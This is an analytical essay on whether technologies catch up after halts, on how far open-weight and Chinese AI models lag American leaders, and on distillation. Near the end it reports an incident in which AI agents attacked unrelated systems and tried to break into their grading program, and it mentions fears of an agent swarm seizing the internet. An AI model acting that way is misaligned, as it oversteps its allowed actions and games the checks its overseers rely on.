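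The war can't explain the whole delay either, since most of it arose after 1947. Heninger attributes the delay to the armed forces keeping jet engines to themselves, which made it hard for private buyers to get one until after 1958, when the Boeing 707 airliner entered service. The record-breakers, however, used old military engines. Breedlove's came from an F-86 fighter. Art Arfons had a General Electric J79, a type that cost over $600,000 new but sold as surplus for a fraction of that, according to *Tinker Celebrates 75 Years*, an article from the US military news service DVIDS. Motor Sport Magazine's *Obituary* of Arfons says he found his on a scrap heap for $625, though accounts of the price differ. When he asked for the manual, a colonel came to tell him that it was classified, so he rebuilt the engine without it.

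Aircraft engines had never stopped improving. General Electric began work on the J79 in 1952 as a more powerful successor to the engine in Breedlove's car, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *General Electric J79 Turbojet*. Between 1939 and 1962 the land speed record rose by 7 per cent, while the official airspeed record rose from 469 to 1,666 mph. Builders of record cars had followed military aviation for decades, since nearly every record car from 1924 onwards had an aircraft engine. Their rapid progress in the 1960s was therefore another case of catch-up growth. In the formula for permanent delay, the work on jets counts as useful work that continued during the halt. Chip makers' work could count in the same way if it continued during an AI halt.

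Official airspeed records show a halt and then a sharp rebound, although engineers worked on fast aircraft throughout the war. The record stood from April 1939 until November 1945, when a British jet raised it by 137 mph to 606 mph. But a German rocket plane had secretly reached 624 mph in October 1941, a speed no official record beat until August 1947. Only the publication of records had stopped. Anyone who judged an AI halt by published results could also mistake unpublished progress for a lack of progress.

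### Pauses with technical causes

Optical fibre fits the pattern better than cars do. Heninger's graph shows how much data a fibre could carry multiplied by how far it could carry it. The line rises steadily, pauses, and then climbs quickly back to its old trend. But the pause had a technical cause. Engineers improved fibre systems in a series of "generations", and most new generations needed one major change. The fourth needed three at once, so it took longer and brought a larger improvement.

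Particle accelerators, the machines in which physicists collide particles at high energy, have a similar history. Each design improved quickly at first and then more slowly, until physicists switched to a new one. The graph of record energies has three such curves, which begin around 1930, 1945 and 1970.

Heninger rightly excludes both cases, because people keep working on the problem during a technical pause, and their work produces the fast growth afterwards. A halt in AI development would forbid this kind of work.

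### Why rebounds may be rare

Heninger thinks that bans seldom end cleanly, because the people who won a temporary ban are usually still around when it is due to expire, while the industry that opposed it has less money and influence by then. He cites a study by Zach Freitas-Groff of close American state referendums, in which about 40 per cent of the policies were still in force a century later. But the other 60 per cent or so had ended, most of them within a few decades, so bans do end fairly often.

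Some restrictions may remain after a ban ends. In 1974 the US National Academy of Sciences asked scientists to stop experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. A year later, a conference at Asilomar in California replaced the ban with strict guidelines. Regulators have since relaxed some of these guidelines, but the rules are still stricter than before 1974.

The persistence of bans helps explain why examples of rebounds are scarce. It is weak evidence of how fast a technology would advance if a ban ended, which matters more for estimating permanent delay. Heninger's other two reasons are more relevant to that speed.

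A ban on a technology can drive away money and people. Investors fund unprofitable technologies because they expect great things later, and even a temporary ban weakens that expectation. Money might return quickly once the ban ended, but by then students would have chosen other careers and experienced researchers would have moved to other fields. This seems likely after a long halt but may not happen after a short one. Researchers paused some genetic engineering experiments in 1974, but Genentech, one of the first companies in the field, started in 1976, and two years later its scientists had bacteria making human insulin.

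The other problem is that inputs would improve more slowly without their main customers. Makers of record cars buy almost none of the world's jet engines, so a pause in record attempts had no effect on engine research. AI, by contrast, is one of the main markets for graphics processors (GPUs) and the only market for Google's specialised AI chips (TPUs). Gan's estimate that an overhang could recover about half of the lost time assumes no such slowdown. Companies would still need chips during a halt to run their existing models, so demand would fall but not disappear.

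Stein-Perlman adds that developers learn from each training run. A run that uses 10²⁸ calculations would go better if the same company had completed one a tenth that size a year earlier. Progress in AI also brings in revenue, attracts researchers and provides tools for further research, and a halt would interrupt all of these. He concludes that these effects make a full return to the old path even less realistic.

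Heninger expects AI progress to resume at a similar or slower rate after a ban. He has stronger evidence that technologies rarely return to their old trend than that their progress does not speed up at all, since progress on the record cars sped up a great deal.

### Objections from readers

Some readers of the survey thought that its examples supported the opposite conclusion. One asked why the summary was "No" when land speed records had at least partly fitted the pattern. Another pointed to AI, where researchers have often beaten the best results soon after getting better hardware, because the hardware let them try methods that older machines could not run. That is good evidence that AI developers use new inputs quickly. But those researchers had not been through a halt, so their results don't show how much skill and momentum they would have lost in one.

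The most detailed objection concerned warships. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the fleets of the main naval powers, which built very few battleships until it lapsed in 1936. By the end of the Second World War, the United States had added 10 battleships and 141 aircraft carriers, most of them small. Aircraft designers had spent the treaty years improving engines, wings and methods of landing on ships, so the new carriers were far more dangerous than those of 1922. The reader counted each small carrier as 0.3 of a large one and found that American carrier strength had grown eightfold in four years.

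Heninger found a data series on the total tonnage of national navies. It seemed to show an overhang for the United States and perhaps Italy, but not for the other great powers. A specialist in naval history then persuaded him that the data were unreliable. The series mixed warships with support ships and active ships with reserves, and in places it seemed to be wrong by a factor of ten. He could not find a series for the period that was accurate even to within a factor of two.

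He also made a better argument, that a navy's size depends mostly on how much its government decides to spend. The United States built so many carriers because it was at war with Japan. Even perfect figures would only have counted its ships, which is weak evidence of whether naval technology had returned to an earlier path. The treaty may be more useful as an example of what people do during a halt. American designers got better performance from ships within the weight limits, Britain exploited a loophole, Italy understated the weight of its ships, and Japan eventually left the treaty.

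A more basic weakness of the survey is that very few of its several hundred graphs include a halt that had an outside cause and later ended. Even Heninger's best example of a complete ban and a complete reversal, the American prohibition of alcohol from 1920 to 1933, applied to only one country, and brewers and distillers abroad carried on. He could not find comparable production costs from before and after the ban. Americans drank less afterwards than before, which suggests that alcohol had not suddenly become much cheaper, but the ban ended during the Depression, when people had less to spend.

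Suppose only three cases qualified and none rebounded. Even if rebounds followed 60 per cent of such halts, a set of three would still include no rebounds about one time in sixteen. The nuclear test moratorium of 1958–61 is another possible case, but there are not many more.

None of the survey's technologies had inputs that grew as fast as those of AI. The airspeed record took 23 years to rise by a factor of about 3.6. If the computing power available for AI doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, it grows by that factor in eleven months and by a factor of 64 in three years. This makes slower technologies a poor guide to the size of the rebound. It does not prove that the rebound would be large, because developers usually need many times more computing power to improve a model modestly.

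### Returning to the Moon

Six Apollo missions landed twelve Americans on the Moon between July 1969 and December 1972, and nobody has landed since. The United States had cancelled the remaining missions, mainly to save money. No other country has ever landed a crew there, so when the United States decided to go back, it had no more advanced country to copy.

President George H. W. Bush announced a return to the Moon in July 1989, but Congress did not fund it. In January 2004 President George W. Bush announced a new programme that aimed to return by 2020. His successor cancelled it, and NASA, the American space agency, is now pursuing a return through a later programme called Artemis. In April 2026 the crew of Artemis II flew around the Moon without landing. Artemis III will only practise docking with the new landers in Earth orbit. *Artemis III delays could threaten landing on the moon in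 2028* (Sauers, 2026) reported that the mission was three months behind schedule and would launch in the summer of 2027 at the earliest. NASA plans to land astronauts on Artemis IV in 2028, and China aims to land its own before 2030, according to Newsweek's *NASA Chief Warns China Is Closing Gap in ‘New Space Race’*. NASA will choose between landers from SpaceX and Blue Origin after tests show which is better, according to CBS News' *NASA says Artemis program adjustments improve shot at 2028 moon landing*.

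If the landing happens in 2028 as planned, the return to the Moon will have taken 24 years from the 2004 announcement. Apollo took eight years from Kennedy's speech to the first landing, with far worse computers and no earlier landing to learn from. NASA went from its first crewed Apollo flight to the landing in nine months, a pace that its administrator, Jared Isaacman, now holds up as a model.

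Money explains a good deal of the difference. Apollo cost about $26 billion at the time, or roughly $260 billion in 2020 prices. NASA's inspector general estimated in 2021 that Artemis would cost $93 billion between 2012 and 2025, which is about a third of Apollo's inflation-adjusted cost per year. The programmes also have different aims, since NASA now wants to build a base on the Moon. The slow return is therefore an imperfect measure of how much knowledge Americans had lost.

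Some of the old knowledge was easy to reuse. NASA still had Apollo's measurements, maps and Moon rocks. It had also kept sending people into Earth orbit, so it still knew how to dock spacecraft and keep crews alive. Its new Moon rocket uses Space Shuttle engines.

Manufacturing knowledge had survived less well. In 2012 NASA engineers took apart an F-1, the engine that had powered the first stage of Apollo's rocket, and found that the original builders had made many adjustments by hand without recording them all. The surviving drawings therefore did not fully describe the engine. NASA also had to relearn how to make Apollo's heat shield material for the new Orion capsule, and this time it made the shield in blocks. On an uncrewed flight in 2022, gas built up inside the shield and caused it to lose pieces of charred material. NASA took about two years to identify the cause, and the problem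 contributed to the delay of Artemis II.

An AI company would face a milder version of this problem after a halt of a few years, because most of its researchers would still be of working age, while the people who built the F-1 had retired.

### Building American reactors again

American utilities ordered dozens of nuclear reactors in the 1960s and early 1970s, but began building none between the late 1970s and 2013. The halt was national, since South Korea and China built reactors during much of that time. Americans kept running about a hundred existing reactors and designing new ones. Engineers developed several generations of better reactors that utilities mostly never built, which one reader of the survey called a design overhang.

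The first test of that overhang went badly. In 2013 construction began on two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, using Westinghouse's new AP1000 design. The owners expected to pay about $14 billion and to finish in 2016 and 2017. The reactors entered service in 2023 and 2024 and cost more than $30 billion in total. Westinghouse went bankrupt during construction, and utilities in South Carolina abandoned two reactors of the same design after spending about $9 billion.

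The designers could reuse their knowledge of reactor physics, but the builders had to find suppliers and workers who could meet nuclear standards and relearn how to manage a nuclear construction site. They also changed the design while building. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission approved nearly 200 licence amendments during construction and start-up, according to *NRC Renews Westinghouse AP1000 Design Certification Through 2066* (2026).

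Much of the delay at Vogtle probably came from the new AP1000 design rather than the long gap in reactor construction. Chinese companies had been building reactors regularly, and their first AP1000 still took more than nine years, compared with just over ten for each of Vogtle's. The Chinese reactors were finished about five years before Vogtle's, but the experience gained in building them did not make the American project quick.

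Heninger argues that even people who want looser safety rules for reactors don't expect a full overhang, in which costs would fall to where the old trend would have led by now. Reactors were getting cheaper in the 1960s, until stricter safety rules reversed the trend. Those who want looser rules say costs could fall tenfold, back to the level of the 1960s, but a full overhang would make reactors a million times cheaper. This argument is weak, as he partly concedes, because the trend covers only 1963 to 1966 and no amount of research would have made concrete and steel almost free. The tenfold reduction is also only a hope, and Vogtle was not close to achieving it.

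The United States is now trying to make its next reactors cheaper by repeating a design it has already built. In October 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission renewed its approval of the AP1000 and included changes made at Vogtle, so that future builders will not have to seek approval for them again. The government has also conditionally offered $17.5 billion in loans for parts that take a long time to make, enough for up to ten reactors (World Nuclear News, *US federal loan to jumpstart AP1000 reactor supply chain*, 2026). Cameco expects the loans to shorten construction by up to three years, but it has an interest in saying so because it owns 49 per cent of Westinghouse, which designed the AP1000.

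The United States can also learn from South Korea, a former follower that built its nuclear industry partly on American technology and then kept building reactors at home and in the United Arab Emirates. The South Korean manufacturer Doosan made the reactor vessels for Vogtle. World Nuclear News' *USA, South Korea targeting six AP1000 and two APR1400 units* (2026) describes a $120 billion agreement to build six AP1000s and two reactors of South Korea's own design in the United States. Westinghouse expects to receive about $2 billion in value for each South Korean reactor, partly because the design uses its technology. The two governments have not yet announced sites, so nobody knows whether South Korean help will make these reactors quicker to build than Vogtle's.

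## AI developers following the leaders, 2023 to 2026

AI development has never halted, so nobody can measure how quickly it would recover from a halt. But it has had leaders and followers for several years, and researchers have often measured the gap between them. The leaders are American companies, mainly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They sell access to *closed* models, whose parameters they keep secret. The nearest followers are mostly Chinese companies, such as DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Zhipu (also called Z.ai). Many of them publish *open-weight models*, whose parameters anyone can download, so most measurements compare open models with closed ones rather than Chinese models with American ones.

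Most estimates put the followers between three and ten months behind the leaders. By comparison, Samsung was about four years behind when it started making memory chips, and postwar Europe was decades behind the United States. A short lag does not show how the followers keep up. They could be making their own discoveries, and so would keep advancing if the leaders stopped, or they could be copying the leaders' discoveries, and would soon have nothing left to copy.

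### How researchers measure the lag

To compare models from different years, researchers need a common scale. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines scores from many benchmarks (standard tests) into the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI. The blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, explains the method behind it. Each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope a, and a model with capability C should score about

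1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 per cent. The steeper the slope, the more a small difference in capability changes the score. Epoch fits C, D and a to all the known scores together. A model therefore doesn't need a score on every benchmark, and a hard benchmark can separate strong models that all score nearly full marks on an easy one.

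In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that open models had trailed closed ones by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months, though its headline figure was three months. Its estimate for January to May 2026 was four months. For each day in that period, Epoch measured the lag back to the most recent date on which the best closed model was not clearly better than the current best open model. This rule favours open models. Epoch recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the data, and counted an open model as level with a closed one if it scored higher in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations. When Epoch required the open model to have the higher score outright, the lag rose to six months.

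Even a perfect scale would leave some doubt about the length of a lag, because developers release models only every few weeks or months. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. By scaling01's estimate, its ECI fell between those of OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex (released on 5 February) and GPT-5.4 Pro (5 March). Kimi K3 was therefore between 4.4 and 5.3 months behind.

The choice of tests makes a bigger difference. Kimi K3 was only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. More than half of that index consists of short programming problems and agent tasks, in which a model works through many steps with software tools. Kimi K3 was good at both. It was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, a seven-month-old model, in advanced mathematics, which counts towards the ECI. Moonshot published its own results on 35 benchmarks, and Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8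 on 30 of them. The 35 benchmarks included no tests of very long documents and little serious mathematics.

Followers also do better on tests they can prepare for. In 2026, open models were roughly four to six months behind closed ones on nine public benchmarks, but eight to ten months behind on eight benchmarks with private questions. Developers can train on public questions or on very similar problems, sometimes without meaning to. The gap on private benchmarks may be somewhat overstated, because testers often run open models through outside hosting companies to keep the questions secret, and these companies sometimes set the models up badly.

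The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) runs its own tests of Chinese models. In its tests on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract reasoning puzzles, DeepSeek's V4 Pro, released in April 2026, scored 46 per cent. Claude Opus 4.6, an American model released about eleven weeks earlier, scored 63 per cent, and GPT-5.5 scored 79 per cent. The puzzles' official testers gave those two American models scores about 6 points higher than CAISI did, so comparing CAISI's score for DeepSeek with the official American scores would exaggerate the gap. American models first roughly matched V4 Pro's score about five months before its release.

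*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the most recent estimate, measured in days. On 3 December 2026, Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the closed models, and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. The table lists the main figures, including one from Firefox maker Mozilla, which measured the length of the tasks that models can complete.

| Date of estimate | What it compares | Followers' lag in months |
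|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Open and closed models on the ECI, average since 2023 | 3.5 |
| May 2026 | Open and closed models on the ECI, average for 2026 | 4, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| 2026 | Open and closed models on private benchmarks | 8 to 10 |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 and American models on the ECI | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 and American models on the Artificial Analysis index | 1.2 to 1.6 |
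| September 2026 | Open and closed models by length of task | 4.4 |
| December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro and closed models | 3.1 |

The followers' models can already do harm, even if they are some months behind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that Zhipu's GLM 5.3 turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser before users had received the fixes. The attacks cost roughly $1,000 each.

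### How long until the follower gets there?

Each figure in the table is the time since the leader reached the follower's current capability. People who worry about a follower taking the lead usually want to know how long the follower will need to reach the leader's current level, which can be a different number.

If a follower is 8 ECI points behind a leader that has been gaining 16 points a year, the leader passed the follower's current level six months ago. If the follower gains only 12 points a year, it will need eight months to reach the leader's current level. The two lags are equal only when both improve at the same rate.

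The figures in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) suggest the opposite. They use results from METR, a research organisation that measures how long a task, timed by how long it would take a person, a model can complete half of the time. The best closed model could handle tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open model. That ratio is 0.8 of a doubling, and task length for closed models had been doubling every 5.5 months, so they would take 4.4 months to grow by that much, which is the figure in the table. For open models, task length had been doubling every 3.9 months, so at that rate they would need only about 3.1 months to reach the closed models' present level.

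By contrast, scaling01 expected the wait to be much longer than the backward lag. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and a trend line through the ECI scores of the best Chinese models projected that they would match it in March 2027, eleven months later. Uncertainty in the trend line alone put the wait between 8.7 and 14.4 months. Projections from the same data never showed the Chinese models overtaking the American ones, but projections from the Artificial Analysis index showed them doing so within about a year and a half.

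Forecasts like these depend on a few irregular jumps, so they deserve little confidence. In *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, Dborin used scores from Artificial Analysis to predict that open models would reach the frontier on that date. Raschka found that the best open model was 93 days behind on that day.

If the leaders stopped, the followers would have to reach a fixed level, so the forward-looking lag is the relevant one. But the followers would probably take longer than their trend lines imply, because they would slow down as they ran out of things to copy, as they do in the simple model.

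### Catch-up progress and frontier progress

Researchers use "algorithmic progress" to mean two different things. *Catch-up algorithmic progress* is the yearly fall in the computation needed to reach a capability that someone has already reached. *Frontier algorithmic progress* is the improvement in the best models that comes from better methods, for a given growth in computing power. Developers might quickly learn to repeat old achievements with less computation and still advance the frontier slowly.

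Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated that the computation needed for a given level of performance fell about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023. They counted only pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a large body of text. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, later published *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). The paper includes improvements from later stages of training and estimates that the computation needed to catch up to a given level of performance fell 16- to 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025.

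For each of several scores on the Artificial Analysis index, the author listed the models that had reached that score with less training computation than any model before them, then drew a line through those models to see how fast the required computation had fallen. The median of the lines gives a fall by a factor of 16 a year, and a weighted average gives about 60. For example, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after the company's Qwen2.5-72B and was better, although it had used roughly a tenth of the computation.

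Critics thought the method unreliable because its estimates varied so much. Depending on the score, the computation needed to reach it fell by a factor of anywhere from 2 to 30,000 a year, and with less certain data some results were absurd. One problem is that the first model to reach a score can set the starting point too high by using more computation than it needed. xAI's Grok 3 was the first model in the data to reach one of the scores. About a week later, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it with an estimated tenth of the computation, though nobody had discovered a tenfold improvement in that week.

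The author reran the analysis without Grok 3 and another large model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, and the estimates hardly changed, at 16 and 44 times a year. A critic who had blamed those two models for the high result accepted this. Other objections remain. Later models are more likely to have been trained for the tests, and many reason at length before answering, so they need less computation in training but more in use.

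The author expected the computation needed to match a given model to fall about 20 times a year, with an 80 per cent confidence interval of 2 to 200. The critic forecast a fall of about 13 times over the following year and agreed that the old figure of three was too low. If computation were the only obstacle, a follower with a tenth of the leader's computing power could match a given model in about nine months at 20 times a year, five months at 200 times a year, and more than three years at 2 times a year.

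Frontier progress seems to depend much more on computing power. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Their regression attributes each model's score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning to training computation, progress shared by all developers, the developer's own methods, and factors specific to that model. Computation explained 80 to 90 per cent of performance at the frontier. Over the period, shared progress had the same effect as a 7.5-fold increase in computation, while the computation used to train the best models rose nearly 5,000-fold.

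The 5,000-fold rise is probably misleading, because the first frontier model in the data is one of Meta's Llama models, even though the larger and better GPT-4 was already available. Below the frontier, Mertens and colleagues found that methods mattered far more. The computation that major developers needed to reach a low fixed score fell 50-fold, and their own techniques contributed about as much to this as shared progress did.

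Some catch-up progress may depend on the frontier. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) argues that improvements to the core learning method since 2018, apart from the move to the now standard Transformer design, amount to less than a factor of ten. Training data has also improved a great deal, partly because developers use strong models to write material for weaker ones. Developers can now match GPT-2, a 2019 model, for $73 instead of about $43,000. The essay roughly attributes this 600-fold saving to 8 times better data, 6 times cheaper hardware, 5 times better learning methods and 2.5 times better use of the machines.

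That saving works out to only 2.5-fold a year, far below the estimates of 16- to 60-fold. The essay's author had no experience training such models and presented the division as a guess. If the guess is roughly right, a halt at the frontier would also slow catch-up progress, because developers could keep using the strongest existing models as teachers but would get no better ones.

### When the best models almost stopped improving

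The frontier came closest to stalling in these years after GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023 with an ECI of 126. Fifteen months later, the leading closed model was Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 130. By GPT-5's release fourteen months after that, the frontier had risen another 20 points.

In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, a 2026 study for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues attribute the slow period to the leaders' priorities. OpenAI built GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o to be cheaper and faster than GPT-4 rather than much more capable.

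The best open model gained about 15 ECI points in a year, while the frontier gained about 4 in fifteen months. Meta's Llama 2, an open model released in July 2023, had an ECI of 113. A year later Llama 3.1 405B reached 128, which Epoch AI counted as level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Cloutier and colleagues instead averaged four benchmarks, with the best result on each benchmark set to 100. On that scale, open models did not draw level until December 2024, when DeepSeek's V3 scored 94.1 and GPT-4o 95.5.

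The two models had caught up using very different amounts of computation. Epoch estimates that Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B with nearly twice as much as OpenAI used for GPT-4, while DeepSeek trained V3 with about a sixth as much as GPT-4. Meta was behind the leaders in capability but had plenty of chips, so its success is weak evidence of how far copying can make up for a shortage of computing power, and DeepSeek's is better evidence.

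These months are only a partial test of a halt, because OpenAI's researchers kept working throughout on models that reason at length before answering. OpenAI released the first of these, o1-preview, on 12 September 2024, only seven weeks after Llama 3.1 405B and three months before DeepSeek V3. The open developers had caught up with the earlier kind of model, but they had almost no time to show whether they could advance without a leader. OpenAI took the next big step, and they went back to following. DeepSeek released R1, its first reasoning model to attract wide attention, four months after o1-preview.

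#### Later eras

Cloutier and colleagues divide the period since 2022 into three eras, each with its own benchmarks, and measure how long open models took to match the first important closed model of each era.

| Era | Closed model | Open model that matched it | Time taken, in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling, 2022–24 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 405B | about 17 |
| Reasoning, 2024–25 | o1-preview | DeepSeek R1, May 2025 version | 8.5 |
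| Agents, since late 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Kimi K2.6 | 4.8 |

They conclude that the time open models take to catch up halves with each era. Three cases are too few to establish a rule, and the last case depends on which model starts the era. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored higher than Claude Opus 4.5 on their tests, and open models needed six months to match it. On the mixture of public and private benchmarks described above, the lag was shortest around January 2025 and has grown since.

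The leaders also release models much more often now. They released one every 213 days on average in the first era, every 120 days in the second and every 51 days in the third. At those rates, in each era they released two or three new models in the time the followers took to match one. The followers now catch up faster, but they are no closer in number of releases.

Cloutier and colleagues preferred Claude Fable 5 for their daily work, even though Kimi K3 scored higher on the benchmarks they chose. They also caution that developers can train directly for public tests by building practice tasks that closely resemble them.

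Release dates can also understate the lag, because followers may release their models sooner after training than leaders do. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it, and by one estimate Anthropic had finished training Claude Mythos 114 days before it released Fable 5.

### What followers take from leaders

Lack of computing power is the followers' biggest handicap. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) considers three ways in which a company with a tenth of a leader's computing power might keep up. It could discover better methods faster than the leader does, copy the leader's methods, or train its models on the output of the leader's models. Each would narrow the gap only if it helped the follower more than the leader. If both become twice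 as efficient, the leader still has ten times as much effective computing power.

A shortage of chips can encourage inventions that save computation, and DeepSeek has produced several. A company with small training runs also loses less when a risky idea fails. But inventing also takes computing power, and AI companies use most of theirs on experiments. The leaders can also pay researchers more. Junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Google and OpenAI developed the Transformer, the rules for scaling models up, and reasoning models. Epoch AI therefore thinks the leaders are more likely than the followers to make the next big discoveries.

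Leaders and followers both benefit from copying methods in each other's papers, and leaders can learn even more from followers' open-weight models. Staff also carry knowledge in both directions. Some researchers have left OpenAI for smaller companies such as Mistral in France, while many others have left universities for the companies with the most chips.

*Proof that something is possible* probably favours followers more, because the leader has already worked through the failed attempts. Working from little public information, a small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. Several companies likewise produced reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1, sometimes with much less computation. Epoch AI roughly estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with about a tenth of the computation OpenAI had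 used for o1.

Copying still takes time, as it did for South Korean firms with foreign engineers on site. A follower that knew exactly how a new closed model worked on the day of its release might still need three months to train its own version, which is as long as some of the measured lags. In practice, it also has to find out which methods work on its own data and machines. MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more computing power on experiments than on final training runs, so copying has not spared them most of the work.

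*Model outputs* seem to help followers the most, because a follower can use them for distillation. When DeepSeek used R1's answers to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, the saving in computation ranged from several-fold on science questions to more than a hundredfold on mathematics. The savings are probably smaller across a broad set of skills. Olmo 3, an open model whose developers used distillation among other methods, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training text.

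Distillation works less well the smaller the student is. On a mathematics competition, R1 scored 80 per cent. Qwen models that had learned from R1 scored 73 per cent with 32 billion parameters, 56 per cent with 7 billion, and 29 per cent with 1.5 billion. Epoch AI guesses that distillation makes a tenfold gap in computing power several times smaller but does not close it, although a developer that cares only about a few narrow skills can save much more. It concludes that the three ways would probably not be enough, even together.

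The followers have stayed closer to the leaders than this conclusion would suggest. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came within two ECI points of GPT-5 less than six months after GPT-5's release, with roughly a tenth of the training computation, although the estimate of GPT-5's computation is speculative. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, was also surprised that the leaders' advantage in computing power has not widened their lead, according to 4o4-ai's *my bets on open models mid 2026*.

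One explanation is that a company can stay a few months behind the leaders without being able to overtake them. Each model the leaders release shows the followers what to aim for, and they can reach it with less computation than the leaders needed. In Interconnects, Lambert similarly describes open models as being in "perpetual catch-up" because the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), he also expects closed developers to pull ahead where they can train on their users' feedback, which followers can't get by copying a model's answers.

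### How much does distillation explain?

The most detailed public accusation of distillation comes from Anthropic, one of the leaders. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that three Chinese companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Anthropic's Claude models. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of them, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. The exchanges concentrated on programming, software tool use and reasoning. Anthropic says it traced the accounts through technical records, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Just Security reports that OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek's employees to a US congressional committee.

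Anthropic argues that the Chinese companies' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. It has an interest in this conclusion, since it competes with these companies and supports American limits on chip exports to China. Its figures show that the companies tried hard to get Claude's answers, but not how much their models improved as a result.

The amounts of data taken suggest that some developers benefited more than others. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have obtained about 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from Claude, while distilling R1 took only about 4 billion. Lambert agrees that 100 billion tokens could meaningfully improve the later stages of a model's training. If DeepSeek's exchanges were about as long as MiniMax's, it got only about 1.2 billion tokens. That could have taught its models some specific skills, but it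 is hardly enough to account for the models as a whole, unless DeepSeek took much more from other companies.

Lambert also doubts that copied answers can explain the followers' reasoning models. To reason well on many kinds of problem, a model usually needs large-scale reinforcement learning, in which it makes its own attempts and learns from those that succeed. Distillation gives the follower a better starting point for this training, but the follower still has to build the practice problems and run the training itself.

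AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents. Reuters found that distillation had spread from academic experiments to ordinary industrial use, and that the Chinese government was encouraging it as a way to make AI cheaper for manufacturers. In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University chose about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages for a Qwen model. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation was attractive because it allowed repeated use of one expensive query.

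People close to the matter disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese developers catch up. An American official told Reuters that the US government considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was only one factor, along with better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The second view seems more likely, because DeepSeek and other Chinese developers have published useful methods of their own, and distillation cannot supply the reinforcement learning or the chips. But the followers combine their own methods with the leaders' outputs, and no measurement yet separates the effects of the two.

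However much distillation contributes to catching up, it ties a follower's progress closely to the leader's. Anthropic released a new model while MiniMax was still collecting answers from an older one, and within 24 hours MiniMax had moved nearly half of its requests to the new model. If Anthropic had stopped developing models, MiniMax could have kept the answers it had already collected and gone on learning from the old model, but it would have had nothing better to switch to. The Shanghai researchers, who used distillation themselves, warned that relying on it too heavily could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for more advanced companies to make breakthroughs.

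## A slowdown by American AI companies while China continues

In September 2026 the heads of the largest American AI companies said they wanted to slow down. The proposal came from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. This made it important to know how far Chinese developers would get without new American models to learn from.

### Amodei's proposal and the responses

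Amodei gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because companies were using AI to build the next generation of AI, a process called *recursive self-improvement*. The second was what he calls the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to break into the program that was grading them. The damage was small, but he worried that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers.

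He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how AI goes wrong. Researchers can learn a great deal from current models, so he expects that an extra year or two of safety research would greatly reduce the risk.

He proposed a slowdown, not a halt. Each leading company would give outside evaluators roughly the same access as its employees, so that others could check whether it keeps its promises. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult. Democratic governments would also seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, although he expects compliance to be hard to verify.

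Amodei thinks that without such an agreement, American companies can slow down only by as much as they lead China. If they slow by more, Chinese projects that have not slowed will pull ahead, he wrote in a passage that Berkowitz quotes in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). He expects those projects to take risks that American companies are avoiding. He thinks that even if nothing went wrong, China could then dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

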